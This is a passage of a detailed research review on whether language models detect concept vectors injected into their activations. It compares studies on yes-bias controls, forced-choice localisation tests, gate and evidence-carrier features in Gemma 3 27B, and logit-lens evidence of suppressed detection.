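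Ferrara's control results also fit poorly with the claim that no model can detect anything. The control applied random directions at the same layer, and seven of the eight models reported a change more often with a random direction than with the intended alteration. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38.0% of random-direction trials, 6.7% of trials with the intended alteration, and 4.5% of clean trials (4 of 88).

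Ferrara interprets this as a reaction to disturbance in general, because the model did not single out the component he had targeted. But detection in Lindsey's experiment is also a report that *something* happened. By that standard, GLM-4-9B distinguished random disturbances from clean trials fairly well, with a d′ of about 1.4. This might still be a yes-bias, and GLM-4-9B is one model picked out of eight, but the result suggests that the choice of intervention matters a good deal.

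### Why the studies disagree

Model size may explain this result, since all of Ferrara's models are smaller than Gemma 3 27B and far smaller than the models that Lederman and Mahowald used. But larger models didn't always do better in the other studies. Gemma's average detection rate of 38.2% at its best setting was higher than Llama's 31.7%, although Llama has 15 times as many parameters, and OLMo did much worse than Gemma despite being slightly larger. Ferrara's trained Qwen also shows that small models can learn to report changes, but his results provide little evidence about whether larger models do so without special training.

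The type of intervention probably matters more. A concept vector adds something that doesn't belong in the conversation. Multiplying the activations by a constant adds no new content, and the next layer computes almost exactly what it would have computed anyway, because each layer in these models first rescales its input to a standard length. The multiplication has an effect only because later layers add their results to a vector of the wrong length. Opus 4.1 detected concept vectors more readily than random ones, so it would not be surprising if models missed a change of scale.

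In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman point out that models usually need strengths of 2 to 4 before they detect anything, and object that the models may notice only unusual numerical properties of their activations, such as their size. If size were enough, one might expect Ferrara's models to report a change of scale at least occasionally more often than they did on clean trials. They didn't, although larger models might.

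The prompts also differed. Lindsey's prompt asks about an injected "thought" and lets the model answer freely, while Ferrara's adds its question to an unrelated problem and requires the answer in a fixed data format. Macar and colleagues found that requiring a "Detection: Yes/No" format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen3-235B. In a pilot test, Thompson and colleagues also found that asking for a one-word "yes" or "no" significantly lowered the detection rate in a model they had not trained for the task.

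Thompson and colleagues suspect that the free format inflates detection because saying "yes" gives the model an excuse to talk about the concept, but this probably isn't the full explanation. Removing the excuse made little difference to Opus 4.1, and Gemma still detected injections at a moderate rate, without false positives, when the prompt rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. A strict format may instead make the model fall back on a standard answer. Under either explanation, small models given a strict format would be the least likely to report anything.

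Ferrara also ran each model at temperature 0, whereas the other two studies sampled answers. If an alteration raised the probability of "yes" from 1% to 30%, sampling would reveal the difference, but a model at temperature 0 would say "no" with or without the alteration. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on all 190 trials, so a shift of this size could easily have gone unseen. Comparing the logits for the two answers, as Hahami and colleagues do, would have revealed such a shift.

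The search for the best layer and strength explains less of the difference in results. Ferrara fixed the layer at 16 for his main tests, while the other studies tried many layers. But layer 16 is about halfway through Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, close to where Gemma did well, and his tests at layers 8 to 31 in three models also found nothing. Averaging over strengths could not have hidden a working range either. If a tenth of the trials in the strength test had fallen within such a range, and the models had reported 30% of those alterations with no false positives, the overall AUROC would have been 0.515. This advantage over chance, 0.015, is ten times Ferrara's upper limit. If a working range exists for this kind of change, it would have to lie outside the strengths he tried.

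The type of intervention and the way of answering are therefore the most likely causes, and model size may also contribute. A fairly simple direct test would be to inject concept vectors into Gemma 3 27B using Ferrara's prompt, and to scale its activations using Lindsey's prompt. None of the three studies did this.

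## Control questions and forced-choice tests

When a model answers "yes" to whether it detects an injected thought, the injection may have caused that answer without the model detecting anything. A large added vector disturbs much of what the later layers compute, including the balance between "yes" and "no". In Llama 3.1 8B, this disturbance seems to account for all of the apparent detection. Yet the same model can usually identify which of ten sentences received an injection, and a general push towards "yes" would not help it choose the right sentence.

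### A factual question moves just as far

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and told it that they might inject a thought there. They added a concept vector only to the tokens of that sentence, then asked for a one-word answer, YES or NO. They tried eight layers, five strengths and ten concepts. An injection counted as detected if it raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO", so a model that cannot detect injections should score about 50%.

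They then made the same injections but asked factual questions whose answer is "no", such as "Is the Earth flat?" The table shows the shifts in logits for five of the eight layers, averaged over the five strengths.

| Layer | Apparent accuracy, α = 1 | Apparent accuracy, α = 5 | Shift towards "YES", injection question | Shift towards "YES", factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 97.3% | +1.65 | +1.66 |
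| 4 | 49.6% | 70.1% | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | 50.6% | 59.0% | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | 50.7% | 51.3% | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 50.3% | 49.8% | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The strongest injection at the first layer gave the highest accuracy, 97.3%. It shifted the answer by 3.19 logits when the question was about an injected thought and by 3.22 when it was about a plain fact. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01 logits. The difference matters more than the correlation, which would be just as high if the answer to the injection question always shifted twice as far as the answers to the factual ones. Because the average difference is almost zero, there is no extra shift on the injection question for detection to explain.

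Even the strongest injection usually left the answer at "NO". It raised the average score from −3.96 to −0.77, so a sampled answer would be "YES" about a third of the time, up from about 2%.

Lindsey could have missed even a push of this size toward "yes" in his factual control questions, because he counted answers instead of comparing logits. Such a push multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 24, which would raise a one-in-10,000 chance of "yes" to only one in 400, but a 3% false positive rate to 43%. There is no evidence that Claude's push was this strong.

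The match in Llama is surprisingly close, since two unrelated questions should respond somewhat differently to the same disturbance. Both scores also sit about 0.4 logits below the baseline at late layers, which is odd because half of the trials there count as detections. The shifts and the accuracies may have been measured against different baselines. Neither oddity suggests that Llama detected anything, but the control is worth repeating independently.

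### One correlation, two readings

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning* (July 2026), Hahami and colleagues again report the correlation of 0.999, but they interpret it in two opposite ways. They take it as proof of yes-bias in the main text, but in an appendix, where the control question is "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", they conclude that the "yes" answers reflect "genuine sensitivity to the injected activation pattern" and rule out a general bias.

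The correlation of 0.999 supports the main text because it means that the two scores rose and fell together. If Llama had responded only to the question about injections, its score for "1+1=3" would have stayed roughly the same at every layer and strength.

The appendix also gives a second number, −0.006 ± 0.033 logits, as the average signal for the control question. If injections had left the answers to that question unchanged, this would be good evidence against yes-bias. But the main text gives the same number as the *difference* between the two questions, and for a different experiment. The main text describes eight layers and strengths from 1 to 5, while the appendix describes three layers and strengths from 5 to 250. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree to three decimal places, so the appendix probably mislabels the difference as the control question's own shift.

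This settles how to interpret the correlation, but the result comes from one small model that had to answer in a single word. Other models detect fewer injections under strict answer formats. Hahami and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently.

### Causal bypassing

Yes-bias is a case of causal bypassing, a problem Morris and Plunkett thought a yes/no question about the injection would avoid. Suppose a drug gives people headaches and, by a separate route, also makes them complain of headaches. Their complaints would be true and would come and go with the drug, but they would not show that these people can feel their headaches. Showing that would require evidence that the complaints depend on the headaches.

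Concept injection uses a vector to change the model's internal state, then tests whether the model detects the change and reports it. But the vector may also affect the words of the report directly. The right answer on every injected trial is "yes", so anything that makes "yes" more likely will look like detection.

Researchers can use factual control questions to measure this direct effect and subtract it. Alternatively, they can ask a question whose right answer changes while the vector stays the same, so that a fixed push toward one answer can't consistently produce the right one.

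### Which sentence, and which is stronger?

Hahami and colleagues designed two tests of this kind. In the first, they showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and had the model complete "The sentence with the injected thought is SENTENCE". They repeated this with the injection in each of the ten positions, keeping the sentences the same. A model that always gives the same number, or that chooses based on the sentences' content, is right 10% of the time.

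Llama was right 88% of the time when a concept was injected at layer 2 with strength α = 5. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 with the same strength and 65% at layer 4 with α = 8, and it fell to chance beyond layer 8. Accuracy also varied a good deal between concepts. "Origami" at layer 0 and "Illusions" at layer 1 both gave perfect scores over 50 trials with α = 2.

In the second test, two sentences received the same concept at different strengths, and Llama had to say which injection was stronger. The researchers then swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel out any preference for answering "1" or "2". At layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% for 2 and 6. It did worse when the strengths were closer together, at 3 and 5. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%, which is no better than guessing.

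These results show that information about an injection's location and strength can reach Llama's answer, so the yes/no test did not fail for lack of information. Nor does a lack of information explain the failures of the small models that Ferrara tested, since a probe could find the alteration even though the answers did not reflect it.

It is less clear that the model is reporting on its own state. An injection may make a sentence stand out, so its number becomes the likely answer to any question about the list. One could check by making the same injections and asking which sentence is the shortest. If the answers shifted towards the injected sentence, Llama would have a bias towards it comparable to the yes-bias. Hahami and colleagues did not run this control, the natural counterpart of their factual questions.

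Their later results suggest that such biases exist. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, Hahami and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the layers and strengths they tried. Before any special training, Llama 3.1 8B picked the stronger injection on 44.1% of trials, and a one-billion-parameter Llama did so on 30.2%. A model that always answers "1" would score 50%. A model that scores well below that must often choose the weaker injection, so some injections evidently push the answer away from the sentence that contains them, which makes the answer a poor report of the injection.

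The results look much better at each model's best setting, chosen from many combinations of layer and injection strength. With five sentences to choose from, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model identified the sentence with the injection about 88% of the time and the three-billion one about 65%, while the smallest Llama model stayed at or below the 20% expected by chance. Three models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, picked the stronger injection of an abstract concept about 85% to 95% of the time. Averaged over a range of settings, however, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model picked the right sentence out of ten only 16.8% of the time.

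Both tests also tell the model that there is an injection to find. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a localisation task that also lets the model answer "none", and compares the model's answers with and without an injection. Changing one set of internal components, the "gate", affects whether the model reports an injection, and changing another, the "router", affects which position it names. A model could therefore be good at locating an injection but bad at saying whether there was one.

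### Why early layers do best

Hahami and colleagues attribute the advantage of early layers to two competing processes: later layers gradually turn the disturbance into an answer, while the disturbance itself fades. They base this on three measurements, each taken after an injection at layer 2.

The researchers first tested whether attention revealed which of five sentences they had injected. Each layer of Llama has 32 attention heads, which each determine how much the current token draws on each earlier one. The researchers checked which sentence gained the most attention from the final token, where the answer forms. In layer 3, the injected sentence gained the most attention in all 32 heads every time. Accuracy was between 67% and 97% in layers 4 to 8, and averaged 37% from layer 20 onwards, compared with 20% by chance.

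Second, they used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits before the last layer, as if the model had to answer early. The right sentence number was the top choice on 28% of trials after layer 4, 60% after layer 12 and 72% after layer 20. So the attention heads find the injected sentence almost immediately, but the model takes many more layers to turn this into an answer.

Third, Hahami and colleagues compared the residual stream with and without the injection. The two became more alike from layer to layer, and the part of the difference along the injected vector shrank exponentially. They call this recovery. On their account, the model can form an answer before recovery erases the signal if the injection is early, but not if it is late.

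The attention results explain well how Llama locates an early injection, but the explanation for its failure on late injections is weaker. Recovery should harm early injections more, because they have more layers in which to fade. A shortage of layers alone can't explain the failure at layer 11 either, because 20 of Llama's 32 layers still follow it. The explanation works only if the heads that matter are concentrated in the early layers. The researchers suggest this, placing the critical window at layers 3 to 8, but they did not repeat the measurements with a late injection.

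A simpler explanation may be that late injections were too weak. The vectors all have the same length, but the residual stream usually gets longer as each layer adds to it, so the same α changes it proportionally less in later layers. This would also help explain why Llama did best at the start of the network, while other models detected raw concept vectors best near the middle. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the injection's size constant relative to the residual stream across layers.

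### A pull towards uncertainty

Yes-bias may have a more general cause. Sridharan (2026) argues in *Introspection or entropy?* that injections raise a model's entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability more evenly over possible answers and becomes less certain of whatever it was going to say. If the model was going to say "no", this loss of certainty looks like a push towards "yes".

He tested 14 open-weight models from five families with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths from 3.5 to 6. Like Hahami and colleagues, he compared the shift towards "yes" on the injection question with the shift on factual questions. The difference averaged almost zero across the models (+0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163), but it varied greatly between them. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the injection question shifted 4.14 logits more than the factual questions,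 while in one with 32 billion it shifted 2.83 logits less.

An average of zero across such different models is weak evidence about any one of them. Sridharan also found that the more strongly a model favoured answering "no" to a question without an injection, the further the injection moved it towards "yes".

If this is right, comparing the two shifts is not a reliable test of detection either. Suppose an injection halves the logit gap between "yes" and "no" on every question. A factual question that starts at −10 moves up by 5 logits, and an injection question that starts at −4 moves up by 2. The injection question's shift minus the factual question's shift is −3, although the injection affected both questions in the same way. If the model also detected the injection, and this raised the injection question by another 2 logits, the difference would still be −1. Llama's exact match in the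 earlier study is easier to interpret if the two kinds of question started from similar scores.

Sridharan reversed the questions to separate uncertainty from a true yes-bias. The factual questions became ones such as "Is the Earth round?", and the injection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A yes-bias should still push the factual answers towards "yes", while a loss of certainty should pull them towards "no". They moved clearly towards "no" in several models, including an 8-billion-parameter Qwen and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The smallest Gemma moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen became more likely to say that an injected trial was a control. Sridharan admits that these results are noisy and that he can't fully explain them. The pattern was much clearer when he plotted each question by its starting score, which showed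 large gaps in either direction shrinking towards zero.

In another test, he injected one concept and asked about either that concept or a very different one. If the injected concept was "masquerades", for example, the question might be whether the model detected a thought about oceans. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched. This is evidence against the models identifying the injected concept, but it is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's view that models can notice an injection without knowing its content.

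A commenter who had run a similar experiment objected that Sridharan left the injection on while the models answered. This adds noise as the model chooses between "yes" and "no", and makes it impossible to tell whether the model identified the concept or the vector directly affected the next word. The commenter's own experiment injects the vector only during an earlier part of the conversation. If the model then names the concept, that information must have come from its stored activations for that part.

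The objection is strong for naming the concept but weaker for detecting the injection. Hahami and colleagues injected the vector only into the sentence, so it was off when Llama answered, and they still found equal shifts. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B detected injections about as often when they stopped the injection before the answer. Side effects can evidently persist after the injection stops.

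Loss of certainty also can't explain all the results. If an injection only brings the probabilities of "yes" and "no" closer together, it can raise the chance of "yes" to at most 50%. Gemma 3 27B reported 66.1% of injections for the concepts it detected best, even though the judge counted garbled answers as "no" and Gemma gave no false positives. Something must have made "yes" the more likely answer for those concepts, though it could be a push toward "yes" that has nothing to do with detection.

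### Changed activations or changed text

Even if a model detects something on injected trials, it may be detecting only that its state is unusual, not that someone changed its activations. Both are true on every injected trial and neither is true on any clean trial, so comparing the two kinds of trial can't show whether the model detects the change itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) therefore adds a third kind of trial, in which the state is unusual but nobody has changed the activations.

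In the "gaslight" condition, the prompt opens with twenty sentences meant to make the model obsess over a concept, such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi." The rest is the usual explanation that the researcher may inject thoughts. The experiment used 32 concepts, with 500 gaslight trials for each, and compared these with clean trials and with real injections at the layer and strength where each model detected them best.

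The models first had to choose between two answers, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the ordinary test, reporting a fair share of the injections and very rarely reporting one on clean trials. But both often reported an injection on gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the ordinary test. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection under any condition, so little can be concluded from its results.

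The researchers then added a third option: that the text had tried to influence the model. Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it strongly favored the answer that its activations had changed. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed to distinguish the conditions. These results held for every prompt wording on which a model had passed the two-way test.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success in the ordinary test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not claim that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach the models to distinguish the two kinds of influence.

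One reply is that knowing that one's state is unusual doesn't require knowing why. Someone who can't stop thinking about sushi may be right about that without knowing whether an advertisement or a neuroscientist caused it. The gaslight prompt is designed to produce this kind of preoccupation, and when the only choices are "injected thought" and "nothing", "injected thought" is arguably the better answer. Singh and colleagues accept in a footnote that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. The standard question is about injections, and their experiment undermines the claim that these models detect injections more than the claim that they detect something about themselves.

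Odd text doesn't always produce a "yes". Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B never reported an injection when Lederman and Mahowald put an unexplained "Bread." into the model's own reply. Twenty sentences of instructions to obsess over bread are much more forceful, and they are easier to confuse with an injected thought because they are about the model's thoughts. It would help to know how reports change as the text grows from a single odd word to a page of such instructions.

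The same worry applies to the test with ten sentences. At the first few layers, the residual stream is still mostly information about the word itself, so adding a large vector there is similar to replacing the word. Llama may find the injected sentence much as a reader spots a garbled line in a list. A useful comparison would be to garble the words of one sentence and see whether Llama can tell this from an injection.

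Passing the three-way test would not prove introspection in the strongest sense either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain length. The rule could be very accurate and would depend on the right internal fact, but it would only react to a cue, as a smoke alarm does. They want evidence that the model represents its state *as* its own, which is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion. Testing for this would require cases where the cue and the alteration don't occur together, such as an injection that leaves the length of the activations unchanged. It would also require checking whether the model uses the information for anything else, such as hedging its answers.

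### Ratings that rise with strength

A yes/no answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other answer. Researchers can ask the model for a number instead. Ferrara cites one study that did this over a range of injection strengths, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026).

They used emotional directions instead of concepts such as bread. Each direction runs between two opposites, such as happy and sad, and the set covered wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Their main model was a three-billion-parameter Llama. At each turn of 40 everyday conversations, they asked it to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was "right now". They repeated this at five strengths from −4 to 4, where negative values push towards the opposite pole.

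If the model simply wrote down its most likely digit, it gave the same one or two numbers almost every time. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated an expected rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

expected rating = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the expected rating is 7.4. If an injection changes these to 90% and 10%, the expected rating falls to 7.1, although the most likely digit is still 7.

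The expected rating rose with every increase in strength, for all four directions.

| Direction | Average rise per unit of strength | Approximate rise from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| Interest | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Wellbeing | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.5 |

The ratings rise steadily, with no sign of a strength below which injection has no effect. Five strengths are too few to rule out a small jump between them, and averaging over 400 ratings at each strength would smooth out jumps that occurred at different points in different conversations. Still, the steady rise is what signal detection theory predicts, since it holds that the evidence grows gradually with strength and a sharp-looking threshold appears only when the model has to answer "yes" or "no".

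The pattern was less reliable in other models. Pushing a one-billion-parameter Llama towards focus *lowered* its focus rating, and pushing an eight-billion-parameter Llama towards impulsivity lowered its impulsivity rating.

The ratings also don't show that the model detected an injection. Nobody asked it about one, and a vector that makes a model write more cheerfully could well make it rate its own happiness higher without any self-monitoring, which would be another case of causal bypassing. Varying the injection strength does rule out the explanation that the model infers its rating from the conversation alone, since the conversation stays the same. That explanation works surprisingly well for some other tests. In one that Singh and colleagues re-examined, Gemma 3 27B had to predict a label derived from its own activations and was right 48% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw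 only two names from the prompt was right 57% of the time.

*Don't Ask*, a later version of Martorell and Bianchi's paper, is much more sceptical. Steering still moves the ratings as expected, but asking for a rating changes the state being rated, and the rating mostly tracks the state after the question rather than the earlier state it was meant to measure. In six of seven models, the ratings were on average more closely related to the direction for some other emotion than to the direction for the emotion in question. The model's ratings of itself were also nearly as closely related to its ratings of the *user* as to its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at reporting the particular state they were asked about.

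Pain gives a similar result under stricter controls. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an induced pain state that changes a model's behaviour and can still be read from its activations at the point where the answer forms. The model can be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, it reported pain no more often than in matched control conditions, even when the researchers asked while the state was present. The one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points.

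## What happens inside the model as the injection gets stronger

In Gemma 3 27B, a stronger injection seems to produce a "yes" mainly by weakening internal features that otherwise make the model answer "no". These features weaken gradually as strength rises, and the detection threshold is roughly the point where they no longer outweigh the other influences on the answer. An injection can therefore change the model's internal activity considerably before it changes the answer.

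### The layer that matters most

Besides attention, each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma at layer 37 with α = 4. They then replaced the MLP's output in one later layer at a time with its average output on trials without an injection, leaving the injection in place. Layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. In the reverse test, they gave trials without an injection the output that a component had produced on injected trials. Only the layer-45 MLP raised detection significantly. Detection stayed above half its original rate without this MLP's response, so the model must also detect injections by other means.

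Replacing the output of whole attention layers had little effect. But attention is central to the localisation task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, where the injection goes into just one of ten tokens. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 32 middle-layer attention heads at the last token of the prompt with those from a clean run, the models answered "none" more often.

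The two results probably differ because the tasks apply the injection to different tokens. If the injection affects a single token, only attention can carry information about it to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. In the standard trial, the injection is also present on the last token, so the MLPs there can respond to it directly.

### Gates and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to find out what the MLPs respond to. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP that breaks the MLP's output into many features. Each feature has an activity of zero or more and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to that activity.

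Each feature was scored by how strongly it favoured "Yes" or "No" at the end of the prompt. The 200 that most favoured "No" are the candidate gate features. The top one, in layer 45, is most active on ordinary text that leads up to an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO".

This gate is most active when nothing is injected. Its activity falls as α moves away from zero in either direction (a negative α means injecting the reversed vector), so a plot of its activity against α forms an inverted V. Many of the other gates show the same pattern.

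A single feature cannot get this shape directly from the injected vector, because if adding the "bread" vector lowers its activity, subtracting the vector should raise it. The researchers therefore looked for intermediate features that become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output reduces the gates' activity. They call these evidence carriers. If some carriers respond to a vector and others to its reverse, injecting either one will reduce the gate's activity.

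There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and they are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. The gates are in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as a geology feature that responds to "granite", while others respond to many concepts. One of the general ones normally responds to interjections in informal writing.

The steady rise with strength was one of the criteria for choosing the carriers, so it isn't a finding in itself. The better evidence comes from changing the features and seeing what happens. To do this, the researchers added

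(T − F) × d

to the MLP's output, where F is the feature's current activity, T is the activity they wanted it to have, and d is the direction it adds. They call one version "ablation", which usually means removing something. Here it means setting a feature to its activity on a clean trial. For a gate, this *raises* the activity that the injection had lowered.

| Trials | What the researchers replaced | What they replaced it with | Result |
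|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | Activity of up to 200 gates | Their activity without an injection | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Clean | Activity of the gates | Their activity with an injection | Up to 25.1% report an injection |
| Injected | Activity of 441,000 carriers | Their activity without an injection | Detection falls from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| Clean | Activity of the carriers | Their activity with an injection | About 10.5% report an injection |
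| Injected | Activity of the 200 features that most favour "Yes" | Their activity without an injection | No meaningful change in detection |
| Injected, six concepts | Activity of all the top gate's carriers | Their activity without an injection | The gate's activity rises from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 |

Restoring the gates, which undoes the injection's effect on at most 200 features, removes about three quarters of the detections. The size of this effect is more informative than its direction, since the researchers chose the gates for favouring "No". Nothing similar happens with the features that favour "Yes", which suggests that the model answers "yes" when its default "no" weakens, without needing a separate signal for "yes".

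The carriers differ in that any small group of them has little effect, but their link to the gates is fairly clear. At α = 4, restoring the carriers to their clean values roughly doubled the top gate's activity, even for concepts the model never detected.

Carriers also seem to contain more information than gates about which concept the researchers injected. When they wrote the "yes" themselves, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Restoring the gates lowered this to 46.2%, and restoring the carriers lowered it to 38.3%.

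All of these results except the layer-45 replacement depend on the transcoders. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* points out that a transcoder's features may not exactly match the model's own computation. The layer-45 replacement is cruder, but it manipulates the model directly.

### How a gradual change becomes a switch

Suppose a gate starts at 10 and loses 2 for every unit of injection strength until it reaches zero:

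gate = max(0, 10 − 2|α|)

The vertical bars mean that the sign of α doesn't matter, which produces the inverted V. Suppose also that the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is 2 minus the gate's activity. If the model can only answer "yes" or "no", these invented numbers give:

| Strength α | Gate activity | "Yes" logit minus "no" logit | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 8 | −6 | 0.2% |
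| 2 | 6 | −4 | 2% |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The gate weakens by the same amount at every step, but the answer hardly changes over the first two steps and changes a lot over the last two. The detection threshold is 4, where the two logits are equal. At temperature 0, the model's answer would switch at that point from always "no" to always "yes". So the answers can have a sharp threshold even if nothing inside the model does.

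A second concept might lower the gate by only 1 per unit of strength. At α = 4 the gate would be at 6, well below its clean value, but the model would still say "no" 98% of the time. The concept's threshold would be α = 8, and the output might break down before then.

If thresholds vary between concepts and each concept goes fairly sharply from undetected to detected, then at any one strength many concepts should be detected nearly always or hardly ever. Gemma's results partly fit this prediction. Macar and colleagues found that at α = 4, Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others.

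Another experiment used artificial vectors along the line from the average vector for rarely detected concepts to the average vector for often detected ones. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve along this line and reached 50% slightly beyond the average for often detected concepts.

The example's single gate is too simple an explanation, though. For the six concepts the researchers examined closely, the top gate was still fairly active at α = 4, even for "trees", which Gemma detected 97% of the time. So this gate does not have to shut off completely before Gemma answers "yes". Its activity also only weakly predicts which concepts Gemma will detect (the correlation with detection was −0.228). The answer must depend on many gates together, and probably on other features too.

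The order of the layers also helps explain why late injections are hard to detect. A vector added after layer 45, however strong, cannot affect that layer's gates before the model starts to answer.

### More than one direction

A much simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues took the difference between the average vector of often detected concepts and that of rarely detected ones. They then split each concept vector into the part along that difference and the remainder, and swapped one of the two parts with the same part of a random concept's vector from the other group.

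| Concepts | Detection with the original vector | After swapping the part along the direction | After swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Swapping the part along this direction and swapping the remainder had similar effects on the two groups' detection rates. If only this direction mattered, the first swap would have reversed those rates and the second would have done nothing. Swapping the remainder made an even larger difference when the researchers instead used the direction that best predicted detection rates, so the result does not depend on this particular choice of direction.

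They also found three further directions, all perpendicular to the first, that each triggered detection when injected alone with either sign. One runs from casual to formal language, and another from emotions to careers. A single direction favouring "yes" could not produce a "yes" with both signs.

In the earlier experiment with differences between concept vectors, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of often detected concepts, but in only 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. Gemma therefore seems more sensitive to some kinds of disturbance than to others, regardless of their sign.

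The first direction still matters, and its meaning slightly complicates the claim that Gemma detects injections. It runs from uncertainty towards factual content, and injecting it on ordinary prompts made Gemma's answers more enthusiastic and assertive. Some concepts may therefore get a "yes" partly because their vectors make the model more assertive in general. Macar and colleagues accept that such an effect may contribute.

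These tests count against the simplest kind of yes-bias but don't rule out others. The gates respond to "no" in many kinds of text, and one of the top three responds to phrases such as "to no avail" and "look no further". If an injection weakens a general tendency to say "no", it could also push the model towards "yes" on other questions. One could test this by measuring the same gates while Gemma answers "Can humans breathe underwater?" during an injection. If the gates' activations fall just as far and the model still says "no", something specific to the question must be keeping the answer at "no".

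Singh and colleagues' worry that a report may merely react to a cue applies here too. They see no reason to call a report introspective if the circuit behind it is much like those behind ordinary behaviour, and carriers that respond to geology and gates that respond to "no" look fairly ordinary. One could reply that the way the model combines them matters more. Together, the carriers and gates respond to a great variety of injected vectors and produce a correct report that the prompt alone could not have produced. But this reply gives better support to the claim that the model detects a disturbance than to the claim that it represents the disturbance as its own state.

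### "Yes" in the middle layers, "no" in the answer

If a gradual change precedes the switch, signs of it should appear on trials where the model denies the injection. Lederman and Mahowald looked for these signs in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B using the logit lens. At each layer, they added up the probabilities of different spellings of "yes" and, separately, of "no", including Chinese equivalents for Qwen, and took the ratio of the two totals.

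When the researchers injected one of Lindsey's 50 concepts and the models coherently denied an injection, the ratio rose well above its clean-trial level in the middle layers, then fell in the late layers. Qwen showed the same pattern across all 821 concepts, at the layers and strengths the researchers checked.

The paper gives two very different figures for the size of this rise. According to the main text, the ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level on clean trials. An appendix describes the same graph as showing ratios 10⁶ to 10¹² times as high "throughout the forward pass". These ranges correspond to logit shifts of about 2 to 7 and 14 to 28. The appendix's description is also harder to reconcile with a signal that fades in the late layers. It seems safest to rely only on the direction of the effect.

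Even a thousandfold rise in the odds of "yes" doesn't necessarily mean that the model was close to outputting "yes" at that layer. If the odds were 1 to 100,000 on a clean trial, they would rise only to 1 to 100.

Lederman and Mahowald also measured the ratio on factual questions whose answer is "no". The injections left it at or below its clean level in most layers, so the rise is not a general effect on yes/no questions. But they had found with their hands and cow questions that injections can produce a yes-bias specific to prompts that resemble the standard one. The factual questions don't resemble that prompt, so they can't rule out this bias as the cause of the rise.

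### Injections that end before the question

The models in that experiment were still receiving the injection when they answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed it before asking the question. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model was processing the first user message and a fixed reply. They then turned the injection off, added the question and the words "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". As a model reads, it stores some of the results for each token so that attention can use them later, and any information about the injection had to come from these stored results.

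With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so someone sampling the model's answers would almost certainly conclude that it had noticed nothing. With the logit lens, however, a difference between injected and clean trials appeared at about layer 48. The difference was greatest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials, and then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, also showed a drop in their final layers.

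The readings also contained information about which concept was injected. In another test, the model saw a numbered list of nine concepts in random order, plus an option for no injection, and had to give the number of the injected concept. The researchers measured how much its answers revealed about the concept, from 0 bits for guessing to 3.17 bits for perfect identification. The reading at layer 62 contained 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.66 bits with their best prompt. This information also declined in the final layers.

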